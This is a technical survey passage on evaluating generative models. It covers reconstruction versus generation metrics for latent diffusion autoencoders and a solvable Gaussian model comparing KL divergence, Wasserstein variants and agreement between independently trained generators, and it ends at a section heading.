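Tolstikhin and colleagues made the connection between reconstruction error and Wasserstein distance exact. Let $G$ be a decoder that always turns the same code into the same image, and let $c(x,y)$ be the cost of moving $x$ to $y$. An encoder $e$ may be random, so that $e(z\,|\,x)$ is the probability of code $z$ for image $x$. Then

$$\min_{\gamma\in\Pi(p,q)}\mathbb E_{\gamma}[c(x,y)]\;=\;\inf_{e:\;\rho=\pi}\;\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\,\mathbb E_{z\sim e(\cdot|x)}\big[c(x,G(z))\big].$$

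The left side is the optimal transport cost between the data and the model. It equals W1 if $c$ is distance and the squared W2 if $c$ is squared distance. The right side is the lowest reconstruction error among encoders whose codes, taken over all real images, have exactly the distribution $\pi$.

The two sides are equal because each is at most as large as the other. If an encoder's codes follow $\pi$, its reconstructions follow the model distribution, so pairing each image with its reconstruction gives a transport plan. Conversely, any transport plan gives an encoder whose codes follow $\pi$. The encoder moves $x$ to $y$ according to the plan, then samples a code from $\pi$ conditioned on decoding to $y$.

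Without the condition $\rho=\pi$, reconstruction error alone does not bound the Wasserstein distance. Suppose the data are −1 and +1 with equal probability. The encoder maps −1 to the code 0 and +1 to the code 1, and the decoder maps both codes back correctly. Generation draws codes uniformly between 0 and 1, so it almost never draws either code that the encoder uses.

| Decoder's output for codes between 0 and 1 | Reconstruction error | W1 |
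|---|---|---|
| −1 below one half, +1 above | 0 | 0 |
| Straight line from −1 to +1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always 100 | 0 | 100 |

The identity gives the right answer for all three decoders if we use a different encoder, which maps −1 to a random code from the lower half of the interval and +1 to a random code from the upper half. The codes are then uniform, as required, and the average reconstruction errors are 0, 0.5 and 100.

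When the codes match only approximately, the triangle inequality gives a bound. If the decoder's output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the code, then

$$W_1(p,q)\;\le\;\mathbb E\,\|x-G(z)\|+L\,W_1(\rho,\pi).$$

For the straight-line decoder, $L$ is 2 and the codes 0 and 1 are a W1 distance of 0.25 from the uniform distribution. The bound is 0 + 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, which equals the W1 distance between data and model. The decoder that outputs 100 everywhere between the two codes is discontinuous at the ends of the interval, so no finite $L$ exists and the bound doesn't apply.

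Exact matching is hard to enforce with neural networks. Tolstikhin and colleagues therefore trained the encoder and decoder to minimise

$$\mathbb E\,[c(x,G(z))]+\lambda\,D(\rho,\pi),$$

where $D$ penalises the mismatch between the two sets of codes. They used either a small adversarial network or MMD for $D$. A low value of this objective does not guarantee a low Wasserstein distance. In the example, the original encoder and the decoder that answers 100 have no reconstruction error and pay only the penalty, which can be small if $\lambda$ is small.

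A variational autoencoder has a stricter penalty, which pushes the codes of each image towards the prior. This amounts to penalising both the mismatch $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$ and the information the code carries about the image. In the example, the second encoder's codes match the prior perfectly, but its penalty would still be $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats because the codes show which number they came from. Tolstikhin and colleagues drop the information term. In their experiments on CelebA, the resulting models generated samples with better FID than variational autoencoders did.

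### Reconstruction FID and generation FID

In latent diffusion, $\pi$ is whatever the diffusion model has learned, so the mismatch $D(\rho,\pi)$ is the diffusion model's error. Researchers usually evaluate the two stages with two versions of FID. For real images $x_i$ with codes $z_i$, and generated codes $\tilde z_j$,

$$\mathrm{rFID}=\mathrm{FID}\big(\{x_i\},\{G(z_i)\}\big),\qquad \mathrm{gFID}=\mathrm{FID}\big(\{x_i\},\{G(\tilde z_j)\}\big).$$

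If the diffusion model matched the distribution of codes perfectly, generated images would have the same distribution as reconstructions, and gFID would equal rFID apart from sampling effects. A large gap between the two therefore comes mainly from the diffusion model.

Reconstruction FID (rFID) ignores which reconstruction belongs to which image, so despite its name it does not measure reconstruction error. It can disagree sharply with PSNR. *Visual Generation Tuning* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports an rFID of 0.49 and a PSNR of 19.23 dB for one autoencoder, and 2.64 and 22.13 dB for another. The first is much better by rFID but has about twice the squared error.

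### Larger codes

The simplest way to improve reconstruction is to use a larger code. An ImageNet image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers. A typical encoder divides it into a 16 by 16 grid and describes each position in the grid with a fixed number of values, called channels. With 16 channels, the code has 4,096 numbers.

Yao, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Reconstruction vs. Generation*, described an "optimization dilemma" in which adding channels to the code improves reconstruction but makes generation worse. They trained a small and a large diffusion model on each kind of code for 80 epochs and calculated gFID from 10,000 images.

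| Channels | rFID | PSNR | gFID, small model | gFID, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.43 | 24.76 dB | 21.20 | 8.80 |
| 32 | 0.24 | 26.75 dB | 31.90 | 11.20 |
| 64 | 0.18 | 28.57 dB | 45.81 | 16.51 |

Going from 16 to 64 channels cuts the squared error by 58% but more than doubles the small model's gFID. Other groups found the same pattern. In Xiang, Tian and colleagues' *Denoising Vision Transformer Autoencoder with Spectral Self-Regularization* (2025), the same increase in channels lowered rFID from 0.62 to 0.19 but raised gFID from 16.98 to 24.22. In *DC-AE 1.5* (2025), going from 16 to 128 channels lowered rFID from 1.60 to 0.26 but also made gFID worse.

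The conflict between reconstruction and generation depends on the diffusion model and its training budget. In the table, the largest code's gFID is 2.16 times the smallest code's for the small model and 1.88 times for the large one. Yao and colleagues compared codes with 16 and 32 channels on models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, and the gap narrowed as the models grew but did not close. These results are evidence that large codes are harder to learn, but leave open whether the larger code would give better generation with enough training.

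Codes can also be too small. Hansen-Estruch, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Learnings from Scaling Visual Tokenizers for Reconstruction and Generation*, varied the number of positions and channels in the code. Reconstruction improved steadily with the code's total size, however they arranged it. Generation was best at an intermediate size, which was 4,096 numbers for two of the three grids and 2,048 for the coarsest. Below that size, the decoder could not reconstruct images well enough, and above it, the diffusion model learned the codes less well.

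They also trained the decoder further with an adversarial loss while keeping the encoder fixed, so the diffusion model's task stayed the same. This lowered rFID from about 1.6 to 0.50 and gFID from 5.5 to 4.9, but PSNR fell from 26.1 to 24.4 dB, which means roughly 50% more squared error. This is the trade-off from image restoration, where matching the distribution increases squared error. Because of it, generation can improve while PSNR worsens, even when the codes do not change.

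Xiang and colleagues looked for the cause of this difficulty in the codes. When they encoded an image of a single uniform colour, the code still contained fine-grained patterns, which became stronger with more channels. A diffusion model has to learn these patterns even though they carry no information about the image. Training the diffusion model on codes filtered to remove these patterns lowered gFID from 16.98 to 14.00 at 16 channels and barely changed PSNR. At 64 channels, gFID fell only from 24.22 to 23.72, so the patterns they removed explain little of the problem with the largest codes.

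### Thirteen autoencoders compared

In *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether reconstruction scores are useful for choosing between different autoencoder designs, which experiments that vary one design do not show. They compared 13 publicly available autoencoders. Five were trained only to reconstruct, including those from Stable Diffusion, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image. Most of the others also used features from pretrained vision networks or an additional training objective. For each autoencoder, they trained diffusion models on its ImageNet codes for 40 epochs and measured gFID.

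The table shows the correlations for the larger diffusion model, without guidance. A positive number means that autoencoders with a better score also tended to have a better gFID. SSIM compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of an image and its reconstruction, and LPIPS measures the distance between their neural network features.

| Score | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
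| PSNR | −0.79 | −0.78 |
| SSIM | −0.77 | −0.78 |
| LPIPS | −0.73 | −0.72 |
| rFID | −0.06 | −0.21 |
| Denoising loss | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Interpolated FID | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The more exactly an autoencoder copied images, the worse the images generated from its codes tended to be. The result was similar with the smaller diffusion model and with guidance, with PSNR correlations from −0.79 to −0.85. Even the denoising loss, which the diffusion model is trained to reduce, predicted the quality of generated images poorly. One reason may be that different autoencoders encode the same images differently, so denoising losses are not directly comparable between them, just as likelihoods are not directly comparable between flows trained on different features.

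Xu and colleagues attribute the negative correlations to the distances between codes. Reconstruction is easiest when different images have well-separated codes. However, a diffusion model creates new codes partly by interpolating between training codes, and codes that fall between separated regions may not decode to sensible images.

Their illustration uses two images whose codes have Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation $s$. If the codes are centred at $-m$ and $+m$, the best guess about which image a code came from is wrong 16% of the time when $m=s$ and only 0.13% of the time when $m=3s$, so the wider spacing is much better for reconstruction. But with the wider spacing, the density of codes halfway between the centres drops to about 2% of the density at either centre, whereas there is no dip when $m=s$.

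Overlap alone is not enough for good generation. Midway between the codes of two images, a decoder trained on squared error would return the average of the images, which is a sensible picture only if they are similar. The study's examples fit this. For the autoencoders from Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1, an image's nearest neighbour in code space was often an unrelated picture, and the midpoint decoded to an invalid image. For two autoencoders based on pretrained features, the neighbours had similar content and the midpoints looked realistic.

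Interpolated FID (iFID) turns this test into a score:

1. Encode each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.
2. Find the 10 nearest codes among about a million training images and pick one of them at random.
3. Take the point halfway between the two codes.
4. Decode these midpoints and compute the FID between the results and the validation images.

In its simplest form, with only the nearest neighbour $z_i^*$ and a straight line between the codes, the score is

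$$\mathrm{iFID}=\mathrm{FID}\Big(\{x_i\},\Big\{G\Big(\frac{z_i+z_i^*}{2}\Big)\Big\}\Big).$$

The default version moves towards the neighbour along an arc instead of a straight line. Moving no distance gives ordinary rFID, which had a correlation of −0.06 with gFID. The correlation rose to 0.63 at 20% of the way and 0.89 at 50%.

Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for testing midpoints. Earlier work had found that diffusion samples gather around certain ridges, which depend on how the ideal denoiser responds to small changes in its input. Xu and colleagues proved that when little noise remains, this response depends almost entirely on the two nearest training codes. If only those two codes matter, the ridge is the line through them. This result supports interpolation but does not show that a trained network's samples lie near the midpoints, especially since it applies only to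 the last part of sampling.

Thirteen autoencoders are also a small sample. If they were chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval for iFID's correlation of 0.89 would run from about 0.67 to 0.97. For rFID it would run from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate positive correlation remains possible. Xu and colleagues chose iFID's default settings after comparing alternatives on the same autoencoders, so 0.89 may be slightly too high. The other ways they tried of combining two codes in equal parts still gave correlations of at least 0.74.

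A more serious problem is that the autoencoders differ in many ways at once. Those trained only to reconstruct tend to have high PSNR and poor gFID, while several of the others give up some PSNR to keep features useful for generation. The correlation could reflect this difference between types of autoencoder, so it does not prove that improving a given autoencoder's reconstruction will harm its generation. Xu and colleagues' advice not to train the encoder for reconstruction at all goes further than the correlations support.

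### Autoencoders built on pretrained representations

Several designs have improved reconstruction and generation together. Yao and colleagues added a loss that keeps the codes similar to the features of DINOv2, a vision network trained on images without labels. At a fixed size of 32 channels, the loss worsened rFID from 0.24 to 0.33 but improved the small diffusion model's gFID from 31.90 to 19.93. The ordinary 16-channel autoencoder was worse than the new one on both measures, with an rFID of 0.43 and a gFID of 21.20. The loss therefore made it possible to use a larger code without worsening generation.

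A representation autoencoder (RAE) goes further by using a frozen pretrained network as its encoder and training only the decoder. The version in the 13-autoencoder study describes each of 256 positions with 768 numbers, or 196,608 in total, as many as the image itself. RAE still had the best gFID without guidance in that study, so code size alone cannot explain poor generation. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025), which introduced the design, reports reconstruction comparable to or better than that of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, along with faster training of the diffusion model.

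Whether RAE improves both depends on the reconstruction score. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, RAE has an rFID of 0.49 and a PSNR of 19.23 dB, while a version of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder has a better PSNR. RAE's reconstructions resemble real images as a group but copy individual images less exactly. Black Forest Labs' *representation comparison*, which uses LPIPS, also shows that RAE's codes are easy to learn at the expense of reconstruction. In the same comparison, FLUX.2's autoencoder reconstructs images better than RAE and the autoencoders of FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion, and its codes are easier to learn than those of the last two. This is a clearer case of improvement in both reconstruction and ease of learning, although the result comes from FLUX.2's developer.

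Later versions try to recover the detail that a frozen encoder loses. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) describes *RAEv2* as averaging features from several layers of the pretrained network, because earlier layers keep more fine spatial structure. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) reports the best reconstruction among the autoencoders it compares, with almost no loss of the pretrained features' meaning. *VFM-VAE* (2025) also builds on a frozen vision network. With the same type of diffusion model, its gFID is 1.34 points better than that of Yao and colleagues' aligned autoencoder. In *RecTok* (2026), generation improves consistently as the code gets larger, the opposite of the earlier pattern, and gFID reaches 1.34 without guidance.

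The conflict between reconstruction and generation returns if training for reconstruction changes the pretrained features too much. In *RPiAE*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained encoder while penalising its distance from a frozen copy. They tried one penalty on the features themselves and another on normalised features. The second penalty ignores changes in the features' size, so it lets the encoder change more.

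| Training of the encoder | rFID | gFID |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on normalised features | 0.16 | 9.85 |
| Penalty on the features themselves, fixed weight | 0.68 | 7.56 |
| Penalty on the features themselves, adaptive weight | 0.53 | 3.93 |

The first version has by far the best rFID and the worst gFID. The last two show that the scores can also improve together, here by adjusting the penalty's weight during training to balance it against the reconstruction loss.

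Guo and colleagues found a similar conflict with an autoregressive model instead of a diffusion model. Keeping the encoder close to its pretrained state lowered PSNR from 26.26 to 23.95 dB but raised the score on GenEval, a test of whether images match their text descriptions, from 0.43 to 0.49. Results from these designs suggest that generation depends on how the codes are organised, and that training for reconstruction harms generation mainly when it disturbs this organisation.

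### Compressed codes for text

The same question arises for text. In *Denoising Blocks, Not Tokens*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) compress 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) into 64 codes, generate new codes with a diffusion model, and decode each one into a short stretch of text. In a preliminary experiment, they averaged the codes of neighbouring tokens and measured how many tokens they could recover from the clean code and from a code halfway to pure noise.

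| Tokens per code | Recovered from the clean code | Recovered from the noisy code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 92.5% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 79.1% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 45.5% |

With two tokens per code, reconstruction is still almost perfect, but denoising has already become much harder. A reconstruction test would miss the difference.

Feng and colleagues then shortened their 512-number codes by keeping only the directions in which the codes vary most. They trained a new diffusion model on each version and scored the text by its perplexity under the language model GPT-2 (lower means more predictable). With 192 numbers, the perplexity of text decoded from real codes rose from 30.6 to 55.7, but the perplexity of generated text fell from 554 to 394. Repetition can also lower perplexity, but it did not cause this improvement, because variety increased slightly. With 128 numbers, the perplexity of generated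 text fell further, to 259, but the perplexity of text decoded from real codes rose to 199, so the codes had lost too much to be useful.

The conflict was stronger when the autoencoder learned its own 192-number code. Between 5,000 and 15,000 training steps, the perplexity of text decoded from real codes improved from 33.7 to 30.8, while that of generated text rose from 2,202 to 3,166. The code size stayed the same, so it cannot be the cause. Feng and colleagues suggest that the encoder stored information in relationships between the numbers that the decoder could use but the diffusion model could not reproduce. Each diffusion model was trained for only 5,000 steps, and longer training might narrow the gap.

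Feng and colleagues also moved one document's codes towards another's. Small moves did little harm, but halfway between the two, the decoder produced incoherent text. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' explanation for images, although it does not show how often generated codes fall into such gaps.

The decoder can learn to handle some of these errors. In the main system, Feng and colleagues continued training the decoder on a mix of clean codes and codes denoised by a diffusion model, without changing the encoder or the diffusion model used for the test. The perplexity of generated text, now measured with a larger version of GPT-2, fell from 127 to 26.6. Reconstruction error on clean codes also fell, from 0.042 to 0.030 nats. Different decoders still made similar mistakes in meaning when given the same faulty codes, so this training could not restore information that the diffusion model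 had failed to generate.

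## A Gaussian model in which the distances can be calculated exactly

In *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, Maillard and Goldt (2026) study a generator simple enough that its scores can be calculated exactly, so estimation error cannot explain any disagreement between them. The data and the generator are both Gaussian, and the generator learns only a covariance matrix.

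### One strong direction among many ordinary ones

The data have mean zero and covariance

$$\Sigma^*=I+\beta\,uu^{\top},$$

where $u$ is a vector of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. The variance is $1+\beta$ along $u$ and 1 in every direction perpendicular to it. Statisticians call this a spiked covariance model. The strong direction represents a factor that affects many variables at once, such as the lighting in a photograph.

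The generator uses the sample covariance of $n$ training examples, with a small constant $\sigma^2$ added to every variance as regularisation:

$$\hat\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_ix_i^{\top}+\sigma^2I,\qquad \tilde x=\hat\Sigma^{1/2}z .$$

Each generated example $\tilde x$ comes from a standard Gaussian vector $z$. Maillard and Goldt follow three quantities, each the cosine of the angle between two vectors with its sign ignored:

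- Memorisation, $m$, compares a generated example with the most similar training example, averaged over $z$.
- Agreement, $q$, compares the examples that two generators produce from the same $z$ after training on separate data sets. (This $q$ is a number, not the model distribution of earlier sections.)
- Recovery, $Q$, compares the directions in which the two generators have the most variance.

Memorisation falls first. A generator trained on one example without regularisation has $m=1$, and as examples are added in a high-dimensional space,

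$$m\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n(1+\sigma^2)}} .$$

At $n=100$ this is about 0.3, whatever the dimension. A generator can have a low $m$ without going beyond its training set. If $n$ is smaller than $d$ and $\sigma=0$, every generated example is a weighted sum of training examples, and $m$ falls only because each sum mixes more of them.

Agreement rises gradually when $n$ is comparable to $d$. For large $d$,

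$$q=\frac{\big(\mathbb E\sqrt{\lambda+\sigma^2}\big)^2}{1+\sigma^2},$$

where $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of the sample covariance of data with no strong direction. The true eigenvalues are all 1, but with more examples than dimensions the sample values spread from $(1-\sqrt{d/n})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$. As $n/d$ grows, they close in on 1 and so does $q$. The strength $\beta$ does not appear in the formula, since one direction in $d$ barely affects the average.

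Recovery has a sharp threshold. Writing $\gamma=n/d$,

$$Q=\frac{\beta^2\gamma-1}{\beta(1+\beta\gamma)}\quad\text{if }\gamma\ge\beta^{-2},\qquad Q=0\ \text{otherwise}.$$

Below the threshold, chance variation in the ordinary directions hides the strong one. The table gives the large-$d$ values for $d=1{,}000$ and $\sigma=0$.

| Training examples | Agreement $q$ | Recovery $Q$, β = 4 | Recovery $Q$, β = 0.5 |
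|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.94 |

With $\beta=4$, the two generators begin to recover the main factor in the data at about 63 examples, when they hardly agree with each other. With $\beta=0.5$, they begin to recover it only at 4,000 examples, when their agreement has already reached 0.94. High agreement is therefore not evidence that the generators have recovered the main factor.

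Recovery can be zero even when the generator has about the right variance along $u$. With $\beta=0.5$ and 1,000 examples, its variance along $u$ is close to the correct 1.5, but chance produces variances of up to about 4 in other directions, so the direction in which it varies most is not $u$.

### Why KL divergence follows agreement

KL divergence does not change when the same invertible linear map acts on both distributions. Without regularisation, the sample covariance is

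$$\hat\Sigma=(\Sigma^*)^{1/2}\,S\,(\Sigma^*)^{1/2},$$

where $S$ is the sample covariance of $n$ standard Gaussian vectors. Undoing the map $(\Sigma^*)^{1/2}$ on both sides leaves a comparison between covariances $S$ and $I$, and neither depends on $\beta$. The KL divergence is therefore the same whether or not the data have a strong direction. With regularisation, this is true only approximately, for the divergence per dimension.

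Maillard and Goldt then bound the divergence per dimension, $\mathcal D$, in terms of agreement:

$$-\tfrac12\ln q\;\le\;\mathcal D\;\le\;2\big[1+\ln(1+\sigma^{-2})\big](1-q).$$

They also add $\sigma^2$ to the data's variances, so that regularisation alone does not count as an error. Their $\mathcal D$ is the KL divergence from the model to the data, the reverse of what test log-likelihood measures. The direction makes little difference when there are many more examples than dimensions. For $d=1{,}000$, $n=10{,}000$ and no regularisation, the total is about 26 nats in their direction and 30 in the other.

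When there are fewer examples than dimensions, the generator has only the variance $\sigma^2$ in the directions that its examples do not cover. At $\sigma=0.1$, each such direction adds 1.8 nats to the divergence with its arguments in the order the paper uses, and 48 nats with them swapped, which is the order that test log-likelihood measures. The bounds therefore do not guarantee a good test log-likelihood. The thin distributions of critic-trained real NVPs scored badly for the same reason.

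### Maillard and Goldt's maximum-sliced distance

Deshpande, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Max-Sliced Wasserstein Distance and its use for GANs*, developed the standard maximum-sliced Wasserstein distance. Maillard and Goldt also take the worst one-dimensional projection but measure the gap along it differently. For two one-dimensional distributions $P$ and $P'$, they use

$$\delta(P,P')=\sup_{|f''|\le1}\big|\mathbb E_P[f]-\mathbb E_{P'}[f]\big| .$$

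The dual formula for W1 limits the slope of $f$, while this one limits its curvature. It is finite only if the two means are equal, because a straight line has no curvature however steep it is. For Gaussians with mean zero, the best function is $x^2/2$, and the distance is half the difference between the variances. The largest value over all directions is

$$d_{\mathrm{MS}}=\tfrac12\,\|\Sigma^*-\hat\Sigma\|_{\mathrm{op}},$$

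where the operator norm is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference. The standard maximum-sliced W2 would instead be the largest difference between standard deviations.

Maillard and Goldt calculated this distance for their generator, again adding $\sigma^2$ to the data's variances. If $\beta\ge1+\sqrt{d/n}$, the largest error involves the strong direction, and as $Q$ approaches 1,

$$d_{\mathrm{MS}}\approx\tfrac12\sqrt{\beta(1+\beta)}\,\sqrt{1-Q} .$$

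When the strong direction is weaker, the distance is $\sqrt{d/n}+d/(2n)$, which comes entirely from errors in the ordinary directions. This is always the case if $\beta$ is 1 or less, and the distance then does not depend on $Q$. Even for $\beta=4$ and $d=1{,}000$, recovery begins at 63 examples, but the distance starts to depend on the strong direction only at about 111. The distance therefore reflects how accurately the generator has learned a strong factor, but it does not visibly change when recovery begins.

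### Two wrong models in opposite orders

More training examples reduce both the KL divergence and the maximum-sliced distance of this generator, so the two measures would rank generators trained on different amounts of data in the same order. To get different rankings, we need models with different kinds of error. Let $d=1{,}000$ and $\beta=4$, so that the data have variance 5 along $u$ and 1 elsewhere.

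- Model A has variance 1 in every direction. It misses the strong direction completely, and its output is white noise.
- Model B has the right directions, but every variance is 10% too large.

When two Gaussians have mean zero and the same principal axes, with data variances $a_i$ and model variances $b_i$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,\text{model})=\frac12\sum_i\Big(\frac{a_i}{b_i}-1-\ln\frac{a_i}{b_i}\Big),\qquad W_2^2=\sum_i\big(\sqrt{a_i}-\sqrt{b_i}\big)^2 .$$

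Model A is wrong in only one direction. Its KL divergence is $\tfrac12(5-1-\ln5)\approx1.20$ nats, and its squared W2 is $(\sqrt5-1)^2\approx1.53$. Model B's KL divergence is $500\,(1/1.1-1+\ln1.1)\approx2.20$ nats. Its squared W2 is $(\sqrt{1.1}-1)^2$ times the total variance of 1,004, or about 2.39.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, data to model | 1.20 | 2.20 | A |
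| KL divergence, model to data | 0.40 | 2.34 | A |
| W1 | 0.99 | 1.55 | A |
| Squared W2 | 1.53 | 2.39 | A |
| Sliced W2, averaged over directions | 0.003 | 0.049 | A |
| Maximum-sliced W2 | 1.24 | 0.11 | B |
| Maillard and Goldt's $d_{\mathrm{MS}}$ | 2.00 | 0.25 | B |

Variants of the Wasserstein distance can therefore disagree even without sampling error. The averaged and maximum-sliced W2 use the same projections but rank the models in opposite orders. Model A's only error is along a single direction, so it adds little to the average.

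The rankings also depend on the number of ordinary directions. Model B's small errors add about 0.002 per direction to both KL divergence and squared W2, while Model A's totals are the same in any dimension. With 500 dimensions, B has the lower value on both measures. With 600, A has the lower KL divergence (1.20 against 1.32), but B still has the lower squared W2 (1.44 against 1.53).

Model A would be useless to a scientist looking for the factor that organises the data. Model B identifies that factor correctly and exaggerates the size of every fluctuation by only about 5%. Model A is better for compressing the data, since it needs about one nat less per example.

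A finite sample may not show that Model B has the smaller maximum-sliced distance by the margin in the table. By Maillard and Goldt's formula, the sample covariance of 10,000 real examples is about 0.43 from the true covariance, compared with 0.25 for Model B. Reducing this sampling error to 0.25 would take 27,500 examples.

### Agreement between independently trained networks

Maillard and Goldt took the idea of agreement from an experiment by Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained pairs of denoisers on non-overlapping subsets of CelebA, each containing 1 to 100,000 faces at 80 by 80 pixels. The two denoisers in each pair then generated images from the same random noise.

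Denoisers trained on 100 faces or fewer reproduced training images, and those trained on 1,000 produced distorted versions of them. When trained on 100,000 faces, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble the closest images in either training set. Their denoising error was almost the same on training and test images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues obtained similar results with photographs of bedrooms and with a second architecture.

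They regarded this as stronger evidence of generalisation than equal training and test errors. But they defined generalisation as low variance, meaning that the learned model hardly depends on which examples it was trained on. They noted that this does not measure bias. Two networks can also agree because they make the same mistake.

Part of the agreement between models trained on separate data needs very little learning. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trained convolutional networks and Transformers on two separate sets of 30,000 faces. A linear generator that used only each set's mean and covariance also produced nearly identical images for the two sets, and these resembled the networks' images. When they split the data so that the means or variances differed, the networks agreed much less. The linear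 theory weakly predicted which noise inputs would lead to the most disagreement (a rank correlation of 0.33). The networks disagreed much more than the theory predicted, so shared covariance explains only part of their behaviour.

Agreement between the two networks also depends on the sampler. Kadkhodaie and colleagues' sampler adds new noise at every step, and both networks received the same sequence. In *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) reran the released networks and found an average cosine similarity of 0.91 when the added noise was the same and 0.02 when it was different. Changing only the starting noise had little effect. In a separate test with a standard sampler, two networks trained on just 500 butterfly pictures each also produced similar images from shared noise, so similar output alone does not show that a training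 set was large enough.

Networks that agree on finished images can still differ in fine detail. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, compared denoisers trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces. At high noise, their denoising directions were very similar, but at a noise level of 0.001, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the cosine similarity was only 0.55. This matters for likelihood because Kadkhodaie and colleagues' bound on the KL divergence,

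$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,\text{model})\le\int_0^\infty\big(\text{denoising error}-\text{lowest possible error}\big)\,\sigma^{-3}\,d\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is now the noise level, gives the same excess error a million times more weight at 0.001 than at 0.1. Near-identical images are therefore weak evidence that the KL divergence is small.

Low agreement is not always a fault either. Wang and colleagues point out that rotating the codes of a GAN or variational autoencoder changes which code produces which image but leaves the model distribution the same. Likewise, for the Gaussian generator, if $R$ is a rotation, $\hat\Sigma^{1/2}Rz$ has the same distribution as $\hat\Sigma^{1/2}z$, but the two outputs for a given $z$ may be very different. Agreement is meaningful only for models whose training determines which image each noise vector produces, as it does for diffusion models. Garnier-Brun,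 Biggio and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* that even in these models, agreement peaks before the test loss reaches its minimum.

### Images with power-law spectra

In real images, variance falls gradually from broad patterns to fine detail, roughly as a power of the rank of each direction, rather than being large in one direction and equal in the others. When Maillard and Goldt fitted their linear generator to CelebA faces and to patches of ImageNet photographs, $Q$ was high even with few examples and had no threshold. The broadest patterns vary so much that the same ones appear in any two sets of photographs.

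To separate this effect from other structure, they proposed the covariance

$$\Sigma^*=F^{\top}D\,(I+\beta uu^{\top})\,D\,F .$$

The matrix $F$ converts an image into another basis, such as spatial frequencies. The diagonal matrix $D$ contains standard deviations that fall as a power law. The strong direction $u$ now describes which frequencies vary together, regardless of how much each one varies.

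This suggests a corrected measure, $Q^*$. For each of the two data sets, Maillard and Goldt take the Fourier transform of every image, divide the coefficient at each frequency by its standard deviation, and find the leading direction of the resulting correlation matrix. $Q^*$ is the overlap between the two directions. It rose sharply with the number of examples on CelebA, on ImageNet patches and on data from the power-law model.

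As a control, they shifted the phase of every frequency in every image by a random amount. This removes correlations between frequencies but keeps the power spectrum. $Q^*$ then stayed near zero, while $q$ and $Q$ did not change. In the linear generator, a high $q$ can therefore come from the power spectrum alone.

Maillard and Goldt also trained ordinary diffusion models on separate subsets of CelebA, with four runs for each size, and calculated the same quantities from generated images. $Q$ was again uninformative and $Q^*$ rose sharply. The result was the same for images from Kadkhodaie and colleagues' networks, which used a different denoiser and sampler. These tests support the distinction between agreement and recovery for trained networks. Maillard and Goldt did not measure KL divergence or maximum-sliced distance for those networks, so the link between the overlaps and those distances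 has been proved only for the Gaussian model.

### Structure that the covariance does not contain

Suppose the data form two equal clusters centred at $+2u$ and $-2u$, each with standard deviation 1 in every direction. Their covariance is $I+4uu^{\top}$, so the Gaussian formulas for W2 and $d_{\mathrm{MS}}$ give the same values as for a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, as with the ±1 coin in the first section. The KL divergence from the data to that Gaussian is about 0.17 nats.

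Suppose two generators both produce only the cluster at $+2u$. Given the same noise, they produce identical examples, so $q=1$, but each misses half the data. The KL divergence from the data to either generator is about 3.4 nats, and it grows roughly with the square of the distance between the clusters. Maillard and Goldt give missing modes as a case where the link between agreement and KL divergence fails.

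The covariance can also miss structure other than clusters. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) studies data with two hidden factors that are uncorrelated but depend on each other. For example, one might be large whenever the other is far from zero in either direction. The covariance reveals only the first factor's direction, which a linear autoencoder finds. A nonlinear autoencoder with a single hidden unit recovers both directions but has a higher reconstruction error on test data, so choosing between the two by reconstruction error would select the linear one, even though it learned less about the data.

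Training a diffusion model helps protect against errors in cluster sizes. If two clusters are far apart, changing their proportions barely affects the slope of the log-density, except in the nearly empty region between them, so learning this slope from clean data gives little information about the proportions. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) showed that noise solves this problem by making the clusters overlap. The paper proved that, for Gaussian mixtures under mild conditions, a small enough excess denoising loss, averaged over noise levels, guarantees accurate proportions. The guarantee depends on the noise schedule, and schedules that give little weight to the levels where the clusters overlap can leave some clusters too large.

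## Diffusion models whose likelihood and sample quality diverge

Two measures can rank a pair of Gaussian models in opposite orders because the models are wrong in different directions. With diffusion models, the ranking depends on the noise levels at which the network errs. Likelihood is very sensitive to errors at low noise levels, while the visible content of an image depends mostly on higher ones.

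### The likelihood bound as a sum over noise levels

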